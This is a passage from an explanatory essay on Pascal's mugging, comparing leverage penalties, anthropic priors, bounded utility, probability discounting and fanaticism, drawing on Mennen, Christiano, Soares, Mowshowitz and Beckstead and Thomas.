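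Mennen shows the difference with a bet. Before anyone exists, the world is equally likely to end up with one person or two. Everyone who then exists may bet on which world they are in, but they can't tell which it is. Under self-sampling, the probability of the two-person world stays at 1/2. Under self-indication, that world gets twice the weight because it contains two observers, so its probability is 2/3.

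Now suppose the agent chooses one policy for everybody, under which each person risks x dollars to win one dollar if there are two people. Half the time two people win a dollar each, and half the time one person loses x dollars. The expected total is

1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × x

which is positive as long as x is less than 2.

| How the agent calculates | Probability of two people | Most it will risk to win $1 |
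| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-sampling, counting its own winnings | 1/2 | $1 |
| Self-indication, counting its own winnings | 2/3 | $2 |
| A policy for everyone, judged by the prior | 1/2 | $2 |
| Self-indication, counting everyone's winnings | 2/3 | $4 |

An agent that adds up everybody's winnings should therefore bet at the odds that self-indication gives. It should not also multiply by the number of winners, because that counts the second person twice. An agent that did would risk three dollars to win one, and the total would fall by 50 cents on average.

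The leverage penalty matches self-sampling. If one of the N people in a world meets a real benefactor, a random person there has a 1/N chance of being that one. Self-indication gives the same world N times more weight because it contains N people, which cancels the 1/N. Mennen objects that the penalty takes its probabilities from self-sampling, whereas linear utility, applied to policies, matches self-indication.

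Self-indication doesn't give a usable answer either. By that rule, the probability that the stranger is honest is the expected number of people who meet honest strangers, divided by the expected number who meet any stranger with such a story. Under a complexity penalty, both numbers are infinite for the same reason the expected population is, so the probability is undefined. Self-indication is also awkward in ordinary science, because a theory that implies a trillion times as many observers as another becomes a trillion times more probable before anyone does an experiment. Critics call someone who reasons this way the presumptuous philosopher.

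One reader of *Pascal's Muggle* reported that Hanson himself accepts self-indication, which gives a world with 3↑↑↑3 copies of the agent 3↑↑↑3 times the weight. A world with a single copy that can affect 3↑↑↑↑3 creatures quite unlike it gets no such increase. The same reader suggested reaching a similar result through Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a fortune in a closed box only if it foresaw that the agent would take that box alone and leave a second, smaller prize. People who take only the closed box treat their choice as determining what the predictor foresaw. They might also treat an everyday choice as one that all their copies make, and multiply its value by the number of copies.

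In the same discussion, the reader described a world in which the choice between the two assumptions determines whether the leverage penalty works at all. Somebody there builds computers with unlimited power and fills them with happy beings, each of whom sees a sign floating in front of its eyes saying that it lives in a simulation. The agent sees no sign, so if it lives in this world, it must be one of the few people outside the computers.

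Yudkowsky first answered that the missing sign was strong enough evidence to overcome the penalty. The reader pointed out that almost any act would then have a gigantic expected payoff, since the agent gives such worlds some probability and has already overcome the penalty. Yudkowsky agreed that this sounded like a problem and wondered whether the missing sign should instead count against the whole hypothesis, as in the doomsday argument, where our early place in human history is taken as evidence that history will be short.

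Under self-sampling, an agent that sees no sign should assign less probability to a large world where nearly everyone sees one, because a random inhabitant of that world would almost certainly see a sign. The world's probability falls in proportion to its size, but only if the agent counts the beings in the computers as part of its reference class. Under self-indication, the world loses no probability, because it contains just as many people without signs as a small world does.

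### Dividing a fixed amount of weight

The multiverse that Yudkowsky used to show that the two penalties are consistent follows neither assumption exactly. It divides a fixed amount of reality among all the nodes of each universe, whether or not they are observers. A reader worked out what an agent with this prior would believe about its own universe. If a program of K bits runs for t steps, and n of those steps belong to observers with the agent's evidence, the program gets a probability proportional to

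2⁻ᴷ × n/t

The size of the universe cancels out, so the agent doesn't presume that the world is large. The density of observers like the agent still matters, and the reader saw several odd results. The agent should suspect that it lives in a universe made almost entirely of computers that simulate people like it, since our universe looks very empty by comparison. It should favour histories in which civilisation is repeatedly set back to the Stone Age, because they contain more people at our stage. It should also expect few civilisations to spread through space, because their descendants would use up steps that could have gone to observers like us. When he published the essay, Yudkowsky said he was worried about what the proposal might imply here.

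An agent could apply a fixed total to its values instead, as Wei Dai suggested. If all the copies in a world share at most one unit of importance, world C matters no more than world A, and every sum converges, including Mennen's series.

Mennen considers how such an agent would treat the stranger. Suppose the agent believes its own share of importance is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the stranger claims to control minds whose combined share is 3↑↑↑3 times the agent's own. Since all shares add up to at most one, he can be right only if the agent's share is no more than 1/3↑↑↑3, far less than it thought. If the agent gives that possibility a probability well below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, it keeps its money, however large a number he names.

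Mennen doubts that the universe comes with shares of this kind. If it doesn't, the agent has to make them up. He sees no reason to care more about an experience in one place than about the same experience elsewhere when neither place contains more of it. One commenter answered that an agent facing infinitely many places can't care about all of them equally and needs some such weighting to have preferences at all. Mennen replied that the universe might be infinite and the same everywhere, so no finite description picks out any place in it.

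### When many agents really do have great influence

Hanson's count fails when great influence is common. For example, a simulator might offer about one person in a billion the chance to stop a speck of dust in each of the next googolplex simulations. The reader who proposed this case thought that each refusal makes the total outcome worse, and suspected that the agent's expected utilities would again fail to converge.

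Choosing a policy changes this case too, but in the opposite direction to Mennen's. Suppose each simulation holds 10¹¹ people, each of whom gets 100,000 specks in the eye in a lifetime. There are then 10¹⁶ specks per simulation, and 100 people get the offer. If they all pay, their payments overlap, because the simulator can't remove more specks than there are. Each payment then removes at most

10¹⁶ / 100 = 10¹⁴ specks

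on average, which is a large number but nowhere near a googolplex. Averaged over everyone, including the people who never hear from the simulator, it comes to the 100,000 specks that each person would have had.

This answer holds only if the agent's choice is correlated with the choices of the others who get the offer. If the others will all refuse whatever the agent does, its single payment does stop a googolplex of specks. The simulator picks people who are likely to refuse, so an agent inclined to accept has some reason to think it isn't like them. Two agents with the same prior over physical worlds could therefore value the same offer differently, one at 10¹⁴ specks and the other at a googolplex, depending on whom they regard as near-copies of themselves.

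### Christiano and Soares on the value of whole universes

AI alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Nate Soares discussed the leverage penalty after Christiano proved that unbounded utilities conflict with some weak conditions on preferences. Soares pointed out that a leverage penalty might get around the proof by making extremely good outcomes extremely improbable. He added that he didn't know how to construct such a penalty properly, or whether it was a good idea.

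Christiano replied that a leverage penalty is a reasonable way to express doubt that one's own decision has a gigantic effect, but that his proof is about how good whole universes are. If one decision can affect 3↑↑↑3 people, there can also be a universe in which 3↑↑↑3 people in ordinary situations make similar decisions and eat 3↑↑↑3 sandwiches. The penalty doesn't apply because none of them holds an unusual position, yet the stakes of choosing a sandwich are just as large. Soares agreed with Christiano.

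The combined prior doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't make large populations improbable enough. Christiano thought that universes with 3↑↑↑3 people were perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less probable than our own. To make the expected number of happy people finite, an agent would have to put the probability of such universes below about 1/3↑↑↑3. He had heard people argue from self-indication that the universe must be huge, but had never heard a serious argument for being completely certain that it isn't.

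Soares then said he wasn't keen on inserting a factor of 1/3↑↑↑3 by hand. He mainly objected to the proof's assumption that an agent must have preferences over every infinite mixture of gambles. He thought a good prior for an agent that is itself part of the world might make the troublesome gambles improbable without a separate penalty, but he stressed that this was only a guess.

Soares and Christiano disagreed more about evidence. Soares suggested that an agent should ignore claims that 3↑↑↑3 happy people depend on it until it has the same kind of reason to believe them as people now have to believe that 10⁵⁰ future people depend on them. Christiano correctly answered that this is not a leverage penalty. The physicist in Yudkowsky's dialogue has this kind of reason when she reads her colleague's equations, but a leverage penalty would still keep her from believing that so many people depend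 on her.

Christiano argued that such beliefs needn't take over an agent's decisions. If 3↑↑↑3 lives can depend on a few crucial events, a universe of that size probably also contains around 3↑↑↑3 people who wrongly believe they are taking part in one. Their mistaken sacrifices add up to a loss comparable with what is at stake in the real event. An agent that counts both the sacrifices and the stakes will act on the belief only if it has ordinary evidence that its own time is crucial.

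Like the answer about impostors, this argument depends on there being enough deluded people to balance the stakes. Christiano acknowledged that it requires a necessary link between what has value and what makes decisions, which he found plausible but not obvious. The argument would fail for an agent that values paperclips, because paperclips have no beliefs and so can't be deluded, however many there are.

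He also argued that the problem arises with numbers far smaller than 3↑↑↑3. He gave at least a 5% chance that a civilisation could keep going almost indefinitely on computers that use hardly any energy, which might multiply the number of happy lives by far more than 10¹⁰⁰. There might be a 1% chance that such a civilisation also gets exponential returns on the resources it gathers early. If so, it is unclear whether spreading through space faster raises the value of the future by 1% or by 100%. Other possibilities, such as a much larger universe full of civilisations like ours, would outweigh both, and one can defend almost any priority by matching these possibilities up in different ways.

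Soares was not persuaded. He thought that regions nobody can reach shouldn't affect a decision, that accumulating errors would limit the efficient computers, and that the wilder hypotheses might be confused in some way nobody has yet identified.

Christiano thought that the imagined cases would count against unbounded utility even if 3↑↑↑3 people could never exist. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and then learns that B can't happen. These circular preferences will never cause trouble in practice, but they still show that the intuitions behind them were unreliable. Soares largely accepted this, and said that a defender of unbounded utility would have to explain what is wrong with the thought experiments as well as why the situations they describe never occur.

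### Refusing as a policy

In his reply to Yudkowsky, Zvi Mowshowitz defends refusing to pay the stranger by reasoning about policies. He calls the leverage penalty a crude hack, and would rather change how the agent decides than adjust its probabilities. He thinks the chance that the stranger is telling the truth is far higher than one in a googolplex, but he still keeps his money.

Mowshowitz's reason is that a decision is the output of a rule, and other people respond to the rule. Robbers carry guns because people hand over their wallets at gunpoint. If people also handed them over to anyone with a banana, robbers would carry bananas. Similarly, an agent that pays for unsupported claims will hear more of them. Mowshowitz wants a rule that treats 3↑↑↑3 and 3↑↑↑↑3 alike when the only basis for the number is that somebody said it. He would respond to a larger number if it came from a calculation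 he could check, such as an estimate of how many birds a project would save.

Under the same rule, he should pay once the sky has opened, since no impostor would go to that much trouble for five dollars. The being might still be lying, perhaps to win a bet with another such being, but Mowshowitz thinks it would be absurd to withhold five dollars for that reason.

This approach lets an agent keep sensible beliefs, which Mennen thought the leverage penalty did not. In his example, the stranger opens the sky and then says that if he is telling the truth about the 3↑↑↑3 lives, another unlikely claim is also true. Most people would bet on that claim with a third party if the odds were good enough. An agent with the leverage penalty would not, because it is still certain that the stranger is lying about the lives and so has learned nothing about the other claim.

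A commenter pointed out that the losses Mowshowitz describes are of ordinary size, so they are negligible compared with a googolplex lives unless something like the leverage penalty has already made the stranger's claim improbable enough to ignore.

Another commenter doubted that the policy would follow even from the ordinary costs. Hardly anybody makes such offers in real life, and an agent worried about liars could limit how much it pays each stranger, or how many strangers it pays. But an agent that really valued 3↑↑↑3 lives at 3↑↑↑3 times the value of one would ignore those limits and pay every liar who came along, and when its money ran out it would do anything to get more.

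Mowshowitz answered that the costs extend beyond our world, since he can appeal to enormous numbers of people elsewhere just as the stranger does. The people he might save face similar choices and reason as he does, so his decision also settles how they treat their own strangers. It also settles how the stranger's own civilisation behaved in its past, and a society whose members spent their days cheating one another with such stories might never have built the simulation. These people can't all be the one whose five dollars saves everybody else. He suggested that, on average, they can expect to save at most about one life each by paying.

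That limit restores the balance if the agent compares gains and losses per person. With the earlier figures, a policy of paying loses 10⁻¹³ of a life per person to impostors and gains at most one life per person if real benefactors exist. Refusing is therefore right whenever the probability that real benefactors exist is below 10⁻¹³.

But the limit also holds in all of Mennen's worlds, including those that favour paying. A policy of paying saves one life per copy in both world A and world C. World C reverses the conclusion drawn from world B only because it contains N times as many copies. An agent with linear utility adds up lives over everyone instead of averaging them, so Mowshowitz's answer gives it a reason to refuse in world B but doesn't rebut the argument from world C.

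## Bounding utility or ignoring tiny probabilities instead

A designer can leave the agent's prior alone, so that its beliefs can follow the evidence, and change its utility function or decision rule instead. An agent with bounded utility may believe that 3↑↑↑3 lives depend on its five dollars, but it never values them above a fixed maximum. An agent that uses probability discounting still values every life equally, but acts as if any sufficiently improbable claim were false.

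### What a bound does

Suppose that no outcome has a utility above B or below −B. For every act a,

|Σ P(h) × U(a, h)| ≤ Σ P(h) × B ≤ B

because the probabilities add up to at most one. Every expected utility is therefore finite, and the order in which the agent adds the terms makes no difference. This holds for any prior, including the universal prior, because de Blanc's theorems apply only to unbounded utility.

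The bound also limits what a promise can be worth. If the world would have utility u without the stranger's help, an offer that works with probability p adds at most

p × (B − u)

to the agent's expected utility, whatever number of lives he names. Nor does the agent have to reject evidence, as the Muggle did. The physicist in Yudkowsky's dialogue could accept the short equations for dark energy and the googolplex of future people they imply, because she would no longer have to value those people at a googolplex times one person.

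A convenient bounded function is

U(n) = B × n / (n + B)

where n is the number of lives saved. Well below B, each life adds about one unit. At n = B the utility is B/2, and it never reaches B. Suppose, as before, that five dollars given to charity would save a thousandth of a life. The table shows the lowest probability at which the agent would rather give the money to a stranger who promises far more than B lives. The last column gives the longest story it would pay for without evidence if its prior has only a complexity penalty.

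| Bound, in lives | Lowest probability at which it pays | Longest story it pays for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁻¹³ | 43 bits |
| 10⁵⁰ | 10⁻⁵³ | 176 bits |
| 10⁸⁰ | 10⁻⁸³ | 276 bits |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰³ | 342 bits |

If utility is bounded at 10¹⁰ lives, a little more than the number of people now alive, the agent ignores any elaborate story, but it is also nearly indifferent to whether the human future contains 10¹² lives or 10⁸⁰. With a bound of 10⁸⁰, the sums still converge, but a 200-bit story offers about 6 × 10¹⁹ expected lives, and the agent will hand over everything it owns to a stranger who tells one.

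In his exchange with Soares, Christiano was less worried about high bounds. He thought an agent with a very large but bounded utility would behave fairly normally, because its best chance of an enormous payoff is to keep its options open, work out what is happening and stay sane. The table assumes that the only other use for the money is saving a thousandth of a life. If spending five dollars on preventing human extinction raised the chance of a future with 10⁸⁰ lives by even one in 10³⁰, its expected value would be nearly 10³⁰ times that of the 200-bit story. The agent would then refuse the stranger, but only because another unlikely payoff had a higher expected value.

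### Are human values linear?

Mennen argues that nobody's values are linear. He imagines a choice between a future in which humanity is certain to grow into a civilisation of 10¹⁰⁰ people with long and happy lives, and one in which it has a 10% chance of reaching 10¹⁰² such people and a 90% chance of going extinct at once. Under linear utility, the gamble has ten times the expected utility of the certain future. Mennen expects almost everyone to choose the certain future and think the gamble crazy, even though a 10% chance is far too large to dismiss the way one might dismiss a mugger's claim.

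The example counts against linear utility, but not in favor of a bound. An agent with utility equal to the base-10 logarithm of the population also declines, though its utility has no upper limit, because it scores the certain future at 100 and the gamble at about 10. A bound doesn't guarantee the popular answer either. With the function above, and extinction counted as zero, the agent declines the gamble only if B is below 10¹⁰¹.

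In Mennen's other example, a person can either live n more normal years or live one more year and then have it repeated n times, with their memory of it erased each time. If the value of a life were the sum of the values of its years, repeating any year at least as good as the average would be no loss. Almost nobody would accept the repetition, because people care how their experiences fit together.

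Mennen argues from the mugger example that people's utility is bounded. He defines unbounded utility as willingness to give up something of fixed value for any chance, however small, of a good enough outcome. People refuse to do this however good the outcome, so by this definition their utility is bounded. Yudkowsky can reply that people refuse because the probability falls as the promise grows, which is what the leverage penalty provides. Yudkowsky felt uneasy about an agent that pays, after the sky opens, for a 10⁹/3↑↑↑3 chance of doing any good. Mennen takes this as a sign that Yudkowsky's own utility is bounded, since an agent with linear utility would have no reason for unease. But Yudkowsky also said that he might have got the prior wrong, and doubt about a probability would cause the same unease.

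Defenders of linear utility point out that one agent can affect only a small part of what exists. Any smooth function is close to a straight line over a small enough range, so saving 20,000 birds should be worth about ten times as much as saving 2,000. Mennen is somewhat sympathetic to this argument, but it supports linearity only for small changes, and the mugger claims to offer a very large one.

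They also say that distant events that don't affect anyone here can't change the value of what happens here. Mennen answers with an example in which Alice and Bob are both in danger and only one can be rescued. If a copy of Alice is already on its way to a distant planet to live out her life, Mennen would save Bob, because Bob has no other life to live and rescuing Alice would give her a second one.

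### Christiano's impossibility theorem

Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, proved a more general result that unbounded preferences conflict with very weak conditions on choice. The proof doesn't assume that the agent has a utility function, can compare every pair of options, or has transitive preferences.

In the notation below, A < B means that B is preferred to A, and ½A + ½B is a lottery that gives A or B with equal probability. Christiano shows that no preferences over lotteries can satisfy all of these conditions:

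- Antisymmetry: A < B and B < A are never both true.
- Unbounded utilities: there is an endless series of outcomes X₀, X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈, … in which X₀ < ½X₀ + ½X₁, X₁ < ½X₀ + ½X₂, X₂ < ½X₀ + ½X₄, and so on.
- Dominance: if Aᵢ < Bᵢ for every i, then a mixture of all the Aᵢ is worse than a mixture of all the Bᵢ with the same probabilities.

Under the second condition, each outcome is more than twice as good as the one before, measured from X₀. For an agent with linear utility, saving 0, 1, 3, 9 and 27 lives would satisfy this condition, since an even chance of saving three lives is better than saving one for certain.

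The proof describes one lottery in two ways. Let

X∞ = ½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + (1/16)X₄ + …

Half of the probability goes to X₀. Splitting that half into ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + … and sharing it among the other outcomes gives the right-hand column of the table.

| Probability | First description | Second description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | X₀ | ½X₀ + ½X₁ |
| 1/4 | X₁ | ½X₀ + ½X₂ |
| 1/8 | X₂ | ½X₀ + ½X₄ |
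| 1/16 | X₄ | ½X₀ + ½X₈ |

Each outcome has the same total probability in both columns, so the columns describe the same lottery, X∞. But the right-hand entry is better than the left-hand one in every row, so dominance implies X∞ < X∞, which contradicts antisymmetry.

If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, a weaker form of dominance is enough to produce a contradiction. It requires only that a mixture of lotteries, each better than some outcome X, is not worse than X. Consider a lottery with a 1/2 chance of saving one life, a 1/4 chance of losing three, a 1/8 chance of saving nine, a 1/16 chance of losing 27 and so on. Its terms, in expected lives, are +1/2, −3/4, +9/8, −27/16 and so on. Pairing each gain with the loss after it makes every pair negative, so the lottery is worse than nothing. But if we set the first gain aside and pair each loss with the gain after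 it, every pair is positive, so the lottery is better than nothing.

Christiano considers rejecting unbounded utilities by far the easiest way out, but he adds that unboundedness is a claim about what someone wants, and that it isn't clear a proof entitles anyone to reject it. Yudkowsky had earlier taken this position against McGee, writing that "the utility function is not up for grabs" and that he loved life without limit.

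The other options also have drawbacks. An agent can treat all infinitely good lotteries as incomparable, but it will then be indifferent to an extra dollar in every possible world. It can instead consider only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, but Christiano objects that parents deciding how to raise a child already influence all of the infinitely many decisions the child might later face. If only finitely many outcomes are possible at all, one of them is the best, so utility is bounded. He suggests that someone who insists on unbounded utility stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty, but that would leave an AI's designer without a formula for the AI's decisions.

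A commenter under Mennen's post had traced the same conflict to the two standard arguments for having a utility function. Leonard Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from conditions on preferences, and the utilities it produces are always bounded. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem allows unbounded utilities, but guarantees that an agent will maximise expected utility only in gambles with finitely many outcomes. An agent with a universal prior never faces such a gamble, so neither theorem gives it a reason to maximise the expectation of an unbounded function.

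### What a bound costs

An agent whose utility is close to its upper bound will give up almost any further gain to avoid a trivial loss. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates this with two bets on a fair coin. The first pays 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second pays 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years takes the agent very near its limit, it chooses the first bet, giving up an even chance of 10⁷⁰ times as much happy life to avoid an even chance of one more second of misery.

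A lower bound is harder to defend, because extra years of misery don't seem to become less bad as they add up. Suppose the utility of n people being tormented is the function above with a minus sign and a bound of B = 10¹⁰. The agent must choose between tormenting 10¹² people for certain and a gamble with a 98% chance of tormenting 10⁸⁰ people and a 2% chance of tormenting nobody. The certain option has a utility of −0.990 × B and the gamble almost exactly −0.98 × B, so the agent takes the gamble. Without a lower bound, however, the stranger can again exploit the agent with threats.

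If value is bounded, the value of adding people also depends on how much value already exists. Suppose a distant galaxy that nobody here can affect will contain n people with probability p. The agent can create either N people here in exactly the cases where the distant people exist, or n people here in some other cases, which have total probability q.

| Choice | Total population, with probability p | With probability q | Otherwise |
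| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Create nobody | n | 0 | 0 |
| Create N people here | n + N | 0 | 0 |
| Create n people here | n | n | 0 |

Even if p is a trillion times q and N is a trillion times n, the agent prefers the slim chance of n people in an otherwise empty universe to a much better chance of creating N people here, provided n is large enough. The distant people alone then bring the total so close to the bound that N more add almost nothing. With the function above, the agent has this preference once n is more than about a trillion times B. Beckstead and Thomas find it strange that people beyond our influence should matter so much to a choice about people here.

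The same dependence also makes bounded utility favor some long shots. In one of their examples, the citizens of a utopia have good records of an equally happy past, but can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that earlier generations forged the records to hide terrible lives. If the records are true, the total is already near the bound, so further benefits hardly count. A policy that modestly benefits everybody alive if the records are true may therefore rank below one that benefits a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true.

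If n lives exist, one more adds B²/(n + B)² to utility. In a universe with 1,000B lives, each new life therefore counts for about a millionth of what it would in an empty universe. An agent that assigns 99.9% probability to such a universe and 0.1% to an almost empty one will give the unlikely case about a thousand times as much weight in its decisions.

The AI could apply the bound to the difference its own act makes instead of to the total, so that distant galaxies don't affect its choice. But such agents do badly as a group. Suppose a thousand of them each choose between saving B lives for certain and an independent 40% chance of saving 100 × B lives. Each agent values the certain option at 0.5 × B and the gamble at 0.396 × B, so they all choose certainty and save 1,000 × B lives in total. If they had all gambled, they would almost certainly have saved about 40,000 × B.

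Christiano's own preferences suggest a compromise. He cares perhaps only twice as much about what happens in a universe of 10³⁰ people as in one of 10²⁰, and possibly no more at all. Within any one universe, he thinks twice as much flourishing is much closer to twice as good. This keeps a mugger from offsetting a tiny probability by claiming that vastly more people exist, but it also means each person matters less in a larger universe, which Soares found counterintuitive.

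### An agent that is unsure of its bound

A designer who can't decide between bounds might let the agent be uncertain. If it gives probability qᵢ to having the bound Bᵢ, and takes the average of the corresponding utility functions, its effective bound is

Σ qᵢ × Bᵢ

An agent that is unsure of its utility function's bound might average the candidate functions, weighted by their probabilities. If it is 99% sure that the bound is 10¹⁰ but gives 1% to 10⁸⁰, its effective bound is about 10⁷⁸, and it behaves almost exactly like an agent that is sure of 10⁸⁰. If it gives any probability to an unbounded function, the average is unbounded too. Beckstead and Thomas argue more generally that an agent that maximises expected utility across its uncertainty about values must accept extreme gambles if it gives any credence to a theory that accepts them.

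The calculation assumes that one unit of utility means the same thing under each theory. A commenter on Mennen's follow-up doubted that units from a bounded theory can be converted into units from an unbounded one. The agent could rescale each function to run from 0 to 1 before averaging. The function with a bound of 10⁸⁰ would then assign about 10⁻⁸⁰ to saving one person, so the function with the lower bound would determine most everyday choices. But an unbounded function, the kind that causes the problem, can't be rescaled this way, so the agent would still need a separate rule for it.

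Mowshowitz has a different reason for not relying on a tight bound. Several readers told him that people can dismiss the mugger just by noticing that their utility is bounded. He answered that he didn't think his utility should be very bounded, and that the unbounded case matters for AI. If he built a powerful AI, he could give it his own utility function, but he would prefer it to serve an open-ended group of people, including people who don't yet exist. He thinks such a group's utility function is effectively unbounded even if each member's is tightly bounded. Physics limits the group's size, but not tightly enough to solve the problem.

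One reader replied that designers needn't make concessions to people who don't exist yet, since those people have no say in the design. In this reader's view, they count to the extent that people alive now care about them, and existing utility functions already include that concern. Another added that someone who cares about leaving a legacy would pass that concern on to an AI aligned with them, so nothing would be lost.

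The bound on the AI's overall utility depends on how it combines the members' utilities. If it adds up m functions, each with a bound of B, the total has a bound of m × B, which is finite if the designers fix the membership in advance. If anyone who comes into existence becomes a member, the stranger can offer to create 3↑↑↑3 new members and the problem returns. Averaging keeps the result within B however many members join, but an AI that averages sees no gain in a larger population unless the members want one.

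### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

The idea of ignoring very small probabilities is an old one. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in a letter of 1714 that they should count as zero, and Bradley Monton, who defended the view in 2019, named it Nicolausian discounting after him. In its simplest form, the agent chooses a threshold ε and calculates

EU(a) = Σ P(h | e) × U(a, h), over hypotheses with P(h | e) ≥ ε

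If the agent ignores every hypothesis with a probability below ε, at most 1/ε mutually exclusive hypotheses remain. Its expected utility is then a sum of finitely many terms, which has a definite value as long as each term is finite. If ε is 10⁻³⁰, the agent ignores a 200-bit story, whose probability is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, however many lives it involves.

The result of ignoring tiny probabilities depends on how finely the agent divides up the possibilities. Suppose it is offered one life saved for each head in 100 tosses of a fair coin. Each exact sequence of heads and tails has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, which is below the threshold. If the agent treats each sequence as a separate hypothesis, it ignores all of them and values the offer at zero. If it groups them by the number of heads, it ignores only a few extreme totals and expects to save about 50 lives. Beckstead and Thomas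 make the same point about ten years of happy life, which could be one outcome or a vast number of slightly different ones. In a continuous range, each exact value has probability zero, so the simple rule ignores all of them.

An AI with a universal prior would face this problem immediately, because its hypotheses are complete programs that predict every observation. Its designer would have to specify how to group them, and no grouping is obviously correct. The AI would also have to apply the threshold only when choosing actions, not when updating its beliefs, because a true theory of 1,000 bits starts with a probability far below 10⁻³⁰ and would be discarded before evidence could raise it.

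Small risks also add up. Suppose an agent that ignores probabilities below one in a million can save a dollar each day by skipping a safety check, at a one-in-ten-million risk of a disaster. It skips the check every time. After n days the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ

which reaches 63% after ten million days. A single machine wouldn't last that long, but ten million copies of it would run the same risk in one day. The agent could apply its threshold to a whole policy instead of a single act, so that the combined risk counts. Its designer would then have to decide whose acts belong to the policy and over what period, and the answer would determine which dangers the agent could see.

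Christiano points out that ignoring small probabilities breaks dominance even when there are only finitely many outcomes. Suppose an agent ignores probabilities below 1% and prefers a 1.5% chance of saving a million lives (A) to saving one life for certain (B). Now suppose it must choose before a coin toss that decides whether it gets its choice or nothing. A's chance of success falls to 0.75%, so the agent ignores it and chooses B. If it wins the toss, it will want to switch to A and would pay to do so.

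Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version, which they call tail discounting. The agent ranks an act's possible outcomes from worst to best and sets aside the extreme ends, where the chance of doing at least that badly or at least that well is below ε. It then maximises expected value over what remains, and uses the extremes only to break ties. The method doesn't depend on how finely the agent describes the outcomes, because a thousand slightly different happy decades are next to each other in the ranking and their probabilities are added together.

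However, the agent's preferences still change abruptly at the threshold. A chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that falls just below the threshold is no better than a chance of creating a single life that falls just above it, even if the second chance is larger by only two trillionths of a percent. The agent also still takes long shots. With a threshold of 0.00001, it gives up any certain good for a 0.000011 chance of something sufficiently better, which seems almost as reckless as chasing even smaller chances.

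A mugger can exploit the cutoff. Raising a 200-bit story to a probability of 10⁻³⁰ takes about 100 bits of evidence. The agent with the simple rule gives him nothing until he provides that evidence, and then gives him everything because the full 3↑↑↑3 lives enter the calculation. Under the combined prior, the same evidence would multiply the value of his offer by 2¹⁰⁰ but still leave it below the price.

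### Fifty thousand good trades

Bounding utility and discounting probabilities share a weakness, which Beckstead and Thomas illustrate with a story about a dying man. He holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with a probability of 0.999, then a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks excellent. After 50,000 swaps, he has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of living 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ more years, and he dies that night. Yudkowsky had earlier posed much the same puzzle in "The Lifespan Dilemma", crediting a comment by Wei Dai.

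Any theory of how to value such tickets has at least one of three properties:

- Recklessness: for any certain payoff, however good, and any positive probability, however small, some finite payoff is good enough that the gamble on it is better.
- Timidity: however strictly one defines a slight drop in probability, there is some payoff for which no increase in size, however large, makes up for such a drop.
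- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof has the same steps as the devil's trades. If a theory isn't timid, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight drop in probability. A finite number of these drops can take the probability from certainty to any positive value. If the theory is also transitive, it ranks the last ticket above the first, so it is reckless.

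An agent that maximises expected value is reckless if its utility is unbounded and timid if its utility is bounded. Risk aversion doesn't add a fourth option. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, the agent replaces the probability p of a prize with a smaller number r(p), but r(p) × U still grows without limit if U does. Ignoring tiny probabilities makes the agent timid, because no increase in the prize makes up for its probability falling below the threshold.

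Beckstead and Thomas add a case that makes timidity harder to accept. A raffle has a 10% chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An improved machine saves 10,000 lives but has a 1% chance of failing, in which case it saves 999. The next saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails, and so on. Each model saves ten times as many lives as the last in 99 cases out of 100, and one life fewer in the remaining case, so each seems clearly better. The thousandth improved model saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives when it works and nobody when it fails. A timid agent may have to rank it no higher than the original machine, because the chance of saving anyone has dropped from 10% to 9.9%.

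Giving up transitivity leaves an agent open to exploitation. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it can be led to pay a small fee for each trade from C to B, B to A and A back to C. Beckstead and Thomas aren't inclined to give up transitivity and largely leave that option to other philosophers.

A person might also stop using decision theory when the numbers get too large, which is reasonable for someone with other ways of deciding. An AI that chooses by a formula needs a second procedure for those cases and a rule for when to switch to it, and its designers have to specify both in advance.

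### The case for accepting long odds

Some philosophers accept recklessness, which most of the literature calls fanaticism. It has practical appeal for anyone concerned with the distant future. Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) cites an estimate by Bostrom on which reducing the risk of human extinction by one part in 10²⁴ does more good than saving 100,000 lives, although anyone who chose the reduction would almost certainly sacrifice those lives for nothing.

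Beckstead and Thomas suggest that our dislike of such gambles may be unreliable. Nobody can picture payoffs of this size, and in real life an offer like the devil's would make people suspect a trick or doubt their own senses. But they also find that fanaticism leads to serious problems. The standard example is the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each term adds one unit, so the expected utility is infinite, and a ticket for the gamble is better than any prize it can pay. Someone who has played one ticket will therefore want to trade the winnings, whatever they are, for an unplayed ticket, even though the two tickets were equally good before the draw. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory allows a gamble like this, even one that doesn't use expected utility.

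A fanatic must also rank any chance of an infinite payoff above every finite payoff. If a tiny chance of a sufficiently long life is better than a guaranteed century of life, the same chance of an endless life must be better too. The universal prior assigns some probability to worlds with endless happy lives, so a fanatical AI would choose whatever made those worlds most probable and use finite payoffs only to break ties.

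The best argument for fanaticism relies on a principle Russell calls separability: if one prospect is better than another, it is still better when the same distant prospect is added to both. In the earlier table, the choice that offers many more people with much greater probability should therefore remain better whatever the distant galaxy contains. This rules out timidity about the number of happy lives and, together with transitivity, implies fanaticism.

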